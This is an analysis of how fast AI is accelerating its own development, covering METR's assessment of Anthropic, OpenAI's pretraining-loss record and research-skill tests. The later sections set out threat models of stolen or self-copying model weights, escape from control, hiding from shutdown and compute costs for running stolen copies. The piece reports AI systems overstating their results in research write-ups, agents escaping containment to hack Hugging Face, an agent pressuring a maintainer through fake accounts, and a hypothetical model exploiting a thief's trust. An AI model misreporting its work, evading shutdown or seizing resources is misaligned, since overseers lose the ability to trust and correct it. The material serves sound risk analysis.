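If the product of the three steps' strengths is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or compute. The first step has a strength of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last step's strength is estimated at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle step therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each one-point rise in the index, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, has to increase research productivity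 by at least 15%.

To see whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower. The researchers conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

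That conclusion is fragile because 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation also stops at Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then has little left to improve in them. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast on that chip. If two stages of training use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates nearly all the compute needed for one, the total falls only by about half. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, also cautions that gains over a few generations do not imply lasting acceleration.

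The acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the result, as in programming and much of mathematics. Computers can also check many improvements to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these skills is more likely in the near term than one in all skills. AI could then become far better than people at making models cheaper to train while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to measure.

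## How much AI is speeding up AI development now

Four things could show how far AI has sped up its own development: how much code it writes, how many research tasks it does, how well it chooses experiments, and how fast the models improve. The amount of code can rise many times over while the pace of model improvement barely changes. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing that month, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

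### From lines of code to better models

Thomas Kwa explored this gap in a note that METR published in July 2026, when Anthropic was reporting eight times as much merged code per contributor as in 2021–2024. A researcher might spend half the day coding and half on other work, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. If every piece of code needs a matching amount of that other work, even instant coding would free only half the day, so the researcher could get at most twice as much done.

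Under that assumption, the amount of code worth writing could also no more than double, yet Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much. Kwa infers that extra code has some value even without matching amounts of other work, and that researchers have probably gained more than a factor of two. He uses a standard formula from economics for combining two inputs:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

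The exponents are the shares of time each kind of work took before AI. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. The answer hardly changes if the two kinds of work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, as long as staff divide their time sensibly.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, partly because a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. People also ask AI for code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and that about half of what remains after removing the excess might have very little value. Adjusting for both reduces the eightfold rise to about 2.7-fold.

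Better models also require compute, which coding tools don't supply. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has suggested that the pace of progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55.

| Compared with before AI | Taking the code count at face value | After the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
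| Pace of AI progress | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

The 45-fold figure has a different starting year and counts engineers, so it doesn't simply continue the eightfold one. Kwa's formula would convert it to a 6.7-fold gain per researcher, but the discount for low-value code should grow as code becomes easier to produce. According to the filing, Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, though engineers still direct and review the code.

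Surveys can estimate how much AI helps people without counting lines of code. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. The programmers in the 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

METR began a new trial with better AI tools in August 2025 but called its results unreliable six months later. More and more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the speed-up. This kind of experiment becomes harder to run as the tools improve.

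### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they examined the progress of its models directly. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training, compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

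METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

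The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

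METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

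METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it depends on those companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

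Another weakness of the benchmark evidence is that most of it comes from tasks with clear answers. When Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, one of its four measures showed none. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. Progress on Anthropic's index could likewise be faster than progress on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. The best models also now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

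### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

A model's abilities depend on how much compute went into training it and how efficient the training methods are. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute half of the progress, and progress becomes twice as fast. Compute still contributes 0.5 of the new total of 2, so methods have to contribute 1.5, three times what they did before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

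Finding better methods takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making discovery 2 to 3 times faster requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times faster, the square of that speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the present is 10, as if each researcher had ten working days per calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

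Staff estimates have been too high before, so the match between 10 and 12 isn't strong confirmation. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt thought the fourfold gain Anthropic's researchers reported for Claude Mythos Preview was really about 1.6-fold. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

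Forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that.

Cotra's squaring step also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could at most double the rate of discovery, which is less than the 2.5-fold to threefold rise that Cotra's argument requires. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, that is some evidence against the lowest estimates of the elasticity, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew much faster than before.

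### Anthropic's February and August risk reports

Earlier in the year, METR had criticised Anthropic's own account of automated research. The company's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It said that the report's staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

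METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

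The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, as Cotra notes. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

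### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, along with how labs oversee agents and how they divide compute.

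"Led" is a level on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. When AI leads, it does most of a task from a high-level request and a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work measured but had full autonomy in none of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each kind a level of automation. If Claude overrates its own contributions, the 26% figure is too high.

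The 26% doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, people would still have 74% to do and would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure, and the time people spend supervising the AI would lower it.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a trend that was only a few months old, and the tasks that AI takes over last may be the hardest.

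### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI measured the loss of its models, where lower is better, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

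Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would suggest a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure is large partly because the loss had fallen so little before. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training and taught its models to reason, and pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from either.

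Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models.

Even if the acceleration is real, the curve doesn't show what caused it. Larger training runs, better data and automated research would all lower the loss. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need to know at least how much compute went into each model.

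In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He thinks AI could conceivably bring a flood of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

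### Tests of research skill

Experiments can isolate the steps of research that company statistics combine. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

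This matters for the argument about compute bottlenecks, because a shortage of chips holds research back less if a model gets as much from one chip as an expert gets from 2.3. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the gain may not carry over to the large, expensive experiments developers rely on to train leading models.

AI did much worse when it had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to match the gain from a method that people had recently invented, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human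 method's gain, even though they already knew of the method.

That test used only one invention, and Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Most human research projects don't produce anything as good, so a typical human team starting from the same point might also have fallen short. The inflated write-ups are harder to excuse, because a laboratory that relied on such reports would waste time and compute following up false results.

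In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings. Those researchers reviewed and rejected both papers. Two papers can't establish a failure rate, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please, but the result shows that competent engineering isn't enough to produce good research.

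Epoch AI has also tested six recent models on its own everyday work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main public evidence comes from a version of that index. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be wary of Claude's ratings of its own role at Anthropic.

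These results are compatible because *TasteVal* gave the models a problem that someone had already chosen. The other tests required them to find a new idea or recognise which results mattered, and the models were much weaker at both.

### What people still do, and how to tell if the loop sustains itself

AI has nearly automated writing code and running experiments in AI development. It may soon do the same for choosing experiments once someone has defined the problem. People still come up with most of the new methods, decide which problems are worth pursuing and judge whether a result is sound. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

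People also oversee the agents, but automated systems now do most of the checking. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. According to IT之家, another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent.

A doubled pace doesn't show that progress can sustain itself. Anthropic may have had a one-off gain from handing its coding to AI, in which case the pace will level off and then fall as ideas get harder to find. Tracking how long methods take to double in efficiency would help to distinguish a one-off gain from self-sustaining progress. If successive doublings take six months, then three, three and three, AI has sped up research once. If they take six, four, three and two months, while staff and compute grow no faster than before, each improvement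 is probably helping to speed up the next.

A stricter test would hold staff and compute fixed, because a self-sustaining loop shouldn't need more of either. A company is unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips for this, but it could give two similar teams the same compute, let one use its newest models and the other use year-old models, and compare how much each team improves a training method. Repeating this with each generation of models would show whether AI's help is growing fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers might resent being assigned the old models, as the developers in METR's trial did, but an employer can assign people to teams.

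Public contests provide such evidence on a small scale. METR's *Notes* include an analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The analysis separates people's contributions from those of agents. Results on a small model may not hold for leading models, and the relevant records for those are private. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

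## What changes if the weights of such a system get out

Suppose a developer trains a system that persuades better than skilled people do, copies itself onto defended machines and does most AI research without help. Nobody has announced such a system, though the best models of 2026 have part of each ability. Some researchers think that if its weights got out, the result could be deaths on a huge scale or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

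### The argument for catastrophe

Nobody can recall leaked weights. Even a thief who agrees to delete a copy can't prove that no others exist. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that this problem exists even without a theft, because training a large model produces many copies. The weights sit on many chips at once, and the developer regularly saves the unfinished model. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

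The developer also can't correct a copy it doesn't hold. A company that hosts its own model can watch what the model does, close a customer's account, retrain the model when a fault turns up, or switch it off. In simulated exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but anyone who had stolen Mythos 5 would still have the older version. OpenAI's quarantine of the model behind the attack on Hugging Face would have achieved much less if the agents had left a working copy on one of the servers they entered.

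A thief can train away the safeguards in the weights and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, pass on a version that refuses nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists protecting customers and reputation among the reasons legitimate developers release models carefully, and a thief has neither to protect. Removing the refusals doesn't fix faults the thief doesn't know about, such as a tendency to cheat on impossible tasks.

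A persuasive model that is risky for its own developer is at least as risky for a thief who lacks the developer's monitors, test records and experienced staff. If the system had aims of its own, it could produce useful results for months, then use the thief's trust to request more computers or an internet connection. Nobody has observed this, and the incidents of 2026 gave no sign that the models had such aims.

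Finally, whoever holds a system that does AI research can use it to build a stronger one. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. A thief with too few chips to train a rival model could still use copies of the stolen one to develop better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips needed for training. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe itself.

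The successor would have safeguards only if its maker added them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites policies in which developers acknowledge that models with such abilities could cause "large-scale devastation", for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How many copies a given number of chips could run

Developers of closed models don't publish what it takes to run them, but there are good figures for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a program for running models. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, reports that the file takes up 1,561 gigabytes. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory.

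vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for running the model, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It also describes a set-up of 16 GB200 chips, tested with up to 56 sessions at once. One loaded copy of the weights can serve many sessions, and each session can be a separate agent. This gives

agents at once = chips ÷ chips per copy × sessions per copy

| GB200 chips | Loaded copies of the weights | Agents at once |
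|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 56 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 5,600 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 350,000 |

Even 16 chips could do a lot of work. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives costs for serving each user at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent running all day produces 4.3 million tokens. If 500,000 tokens equal one person's day of research, as in the calculation based on Chan and colleagues' figures, 56 agents would do the work of about 480 people.

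Kimi K3 can't replace expert researchers, so the figure applies to a future model of similar size that could. The agents might also run more slowly on GB200 chips at full load, and their experiments would need chips too.

Thieves wouldn't need the newest hardware to run the model. NVIDIA lists a set-up with 32 of its older H200 chips, and Hyperstack, a rental company, ran the model on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. A successful criminal group could afford that, and a government could afford it easily.

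### Theft by a state with large data centres

A state that stole the weights would gain the finished product of a rival's research and could immediately use it for hacking, propaganda, weapons design or AI research. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the theft could erase years of technological advantage. With 100,000 suitable chips, the state could run several hundred thousand agents, or run fewer and use the remaining chips for the experiments needed to develop a successor. A state is therefore the thief most likely to develop a stronger model from the stolen one.

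The developer couldn't stop a stolen copy. Other governments could restrict chip sales, sabotage data centres or threaten retaliation, but only if they knew about the theft. Barnett expects that states may refuse to let inspectors into military sites that house AI chips. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a partial precedent for such inspections, since both countries accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But counting missiles is easier than proving that nobody has kept a file that fits on a few hard drives, so an agreement would probably have to monitor the chips.

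A state that steals the model has good reasons to keep it secret and under control, which makes a wider leak less likely. But someone else could then steal it from either the state or the original developer. The theft could also make the developer less careful, because a company that has just lost its lead is under pressure to shorten safety tests and release its next model early. The state has the same incentive to hurry. A catastrophe could then come from a new model that one of them rushed, rather than from the stolen one.

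### A criminal group or a public leak

A criminal group with the weights could run dozens of sessions at once of a system that is skilled at hacking and fraud and refuses no request. The group could rent the chips to run it, so the chip rental companies and the police would be in a good position to stop the group. But they would first have to notice the activity, and a group that paid on time and launched its attacks from other machines would give them little reason to look.

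A group that wanted to profit from the model would probably keep the weights to itself. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, though verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. If someone posted the weights publicly and thousands of people downloaded them, authorities could no longer stop the spread.

A leak is dangerous because the outcome depends on the most reckless person who can run the model. If the system could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, one person who wanted to build one would be enough, even if most of those who downloaded the model were students and programmers with harmless plans. If a state had the model instead, the outcome would depend mainly on what a few leaders chose to do.

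Criminals and hobbyists are unlikely to build a much stronger successor soon. A few dozen chips can do as much thinking as hundreds of people, but they are enough for only small experiments. The main danger from these groups is therefore what the stolen model can already do, and a leak to them would matter much less if the model were good at research but bad at hacking and biology.

### A model acting for itself

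A model that copied itself out would keep running with no one able to correct it or shut it down. It would have to find its own computers, which is a severe limit for a large model. Wallstreetcn estimates that the whole Kimwolf network of hijacked devices would match only about 40 H100 chips. Hyperstack ran a single copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, linked by fast connections that household devices lack. A large model would therefore need data-centre chips, which it would have to hijack or rent.

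Renting might be affordable. Hyperstack's set-up costs $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day. If it could run 50 agents at once, each would have to earn about $31 a day to cover the rent. That is little for an agent with expert skills, but competition from identical models working legally could drive down its income.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work websites could check customers' identities more strictly to stop such a system from spreading. If the copies were in a few data centres, authorities could find them and cut the power. If they were spread across personal computers, finding them all might be impossible, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* emphasises that there would be no single way to shut them all down.

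The proposals for this situation show that there are few good options. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses two ideas from Vermeer, who wrote a RAND report on the subject. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that tracks down the escaped system and removes it. This AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. The other is software that spreads quickly and uses up the computing power the escaped system needs, though Vermeer doubts that it could compete.

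The RAND report also considers shutting down the global internet or damaging electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett notes that even these measures might fail, because some data centres have shielding. The escaped system could also stay hidden until people restored the machines they had switched off. Replacing the affected hardware would be much safer, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* considers this unlikely unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

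*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that evolution would make the problem worse, because copies that hide better or earn more would replace the rest. That requires the copies to differ in ways they pass on. Exact copies of the weights are identical, so the system would have to change its instructions, its scaffolding or the weights themselves. Such changes are plausible, since the worm in the Toronto experiment rewrote some of its own code, but nobody has shown selection among copies producing a more evasive model.

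People might also gain an advantage over an escaped system as time passes, because chips wear out and very few factories make advanced ones. If people strictly controlled the sale of new chips, a system running on hijacked hardware would have a shrinking share of the world's computing power unless it could influence the sellers.

### How the abilities reinforce one another

Each ability makes up for a weakness in the others. A system that can copy itself still needs money and access, which it could get by persuading people. A persuasive system is easy to switch off if it runs in one place, but copies elsewhere could continue a conversation or a fraud after someone closed an account. If the system could also do AI research, it could get better at persuading and copying, and the extra money and machines it gained from them would let it do more research.

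By December 2026, researchers had observed parts of this cycle separately.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion brings in money | An AI raised charitable donations in an experiment | Observed on a small scale |
| Persuasion brings access to systems | An agent with fake accounts pressed a software maintainer, who rejected its code | Attempted; success inferred |
| Access to machines leads to more copies | Models spread through vulnerable test networks when told to | Observed without defenders |
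| Copies survive while people hunt for them | None | Inferred |
| AI speeds up AI research | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Observed in a company with vast compute |
| A stolen or escaped system builds a stronger one | None | Inferred |
| Stronger models are better at persuading and spreading | Newer models do much better in replication tests; for persuasion, training matters more than size | Partly observed |

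Self-replication can also conflict with self-improvement. Scattered copies of a system are harder to remove, but training a stronger model requires many chips with fast connections. Thousands of such chips in one building use a lot of power and are hard to hide. A model acting for itself would therefore have to choose between staying hidden and improving quickly, while a state with its own data centres would not.

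Better methods of training across distant machines would weaken this obstacle, and Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish them. Until these methods work well on ordinary hardware, the full cycle is much more plausible for a model with a powerful human backer than for one on its own. The system's influence over the thief matters because the backer might not know what the system was working towards.

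### Scarce compute

The simplest objection is that weights are useless without chips. This is a good argument against the scenario in which a lone escaped model overtakes the leading laboratories. If the return to added research effort (*λ* in the growth model) is 0.5, a holder with a tenth of the developer's compute would improve the system at only about 32% of the developer's speed (0.1^0.5), and so would fall behind from the start.

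A thief doesn't have to overtake the developer to do harm. Breaking into hospital networks only requires beating the hospitals' defences, and a few dozen agents might be enough for that. The objection that a thief would have too few chips hardly applies to a state that already has them.

Compute also becomes less of a barrier as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years at the low rate, and 28 at the high rate. The range is too wide to show how long scarce compute will protect anyone, but it wouldn't be long if automated research pushed progress towards the high end.

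### Defenders with equal or better AI

The developer would still have its own copy of the stolen model, and probably a newer one. After the July attack, OpenAI argued that advanced models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them at machine speed (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Defenders would also have far more chips than a criminal group.

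Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model running on its own hardware to counter the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A company can run such a model at any hour, without sending details of the attack to another company. People who argue for keeping weights closed tend to overlook this benefit of open weights.

After defenders find and fix a flaw, the fix still has to reach every machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. In such a case, the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Better AI could shorten the delay by writing and testing fixes faster, but a hospital may still postpone an update because it can't risk interrupting its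 equipment.

The objection is strongest for cyberattacks on well-run organisations and weakest for biological weapons. A bank can use AI to check millions of transactions as they happen, but even an excellent vaccine design protects nobody until factories have made the doses and nurses have given them.

### The short life of a lead

A stolen model loses its value as other models catch up, and in 2026 they were catching up quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a closed model had first reached the same score on a common set of benchmarks.

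| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model. Other measures give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

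On these figures, stealing a model that is already on sale gains the thief three or four months. A thief would rather take an unreleased model. If the developer keeps its best model private for three months before release, stealing it gains six or seven months. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models, and outsiders don't know how much earlier.

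The short lead over other models makes theft less important, but it doesn't make the abilities less dangerous. Preventing a theft delays the danger by only a few months. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities behind its July incident.

A self-reinforcing lead would also weaken the objection. Followers could stay three months behind while the gap in ability became enormous. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency every six months, a three-month lead makes it 1.4 times as efficient as the followers'. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 8 times as efficient, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Followers might also fall further behind in time, since they rely partly on published ideas and on copying the answers of released models. A leader that used its best system only for its own research would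 give them little to copy.

Whether the thief benefits from this acceleration depends on compute. A state that stole the system early and had enough chips could continue improving it and compete with the developer. A criminal group without that compute would have a copy that fell behind the developer's newest system faster than any earlier stolen model did, but the copy could still be dangerous for years to targets such as a hospital running old software.

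The evidence so far doesn't show such a lead. Anthropic's doubled pace could be a one-off gain, and open-weight models had not clearly fallen behind by December. If AI research were becoming self-reinforcing at the leading companies, a widening gap in Raschka's figures might be one of the first public signs, unless the companies kept their best models private.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the assumption that more capable AI will quickly transform the world. They expect AI to keep improving fast and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capability. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

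*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, shows why caution slows adoption. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals slow to trust new systems.

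There is good reason to doubt that a stolen system would quickly strengthen a state's economy or army, since its factories, officials and soldiers would have to change how they work. The same reasoning applies poorly to criminals, because a gang doesn't need a clinical trial or a regulator's approval, and it can accept a tool that fails two times out of three if the third attempt pays.

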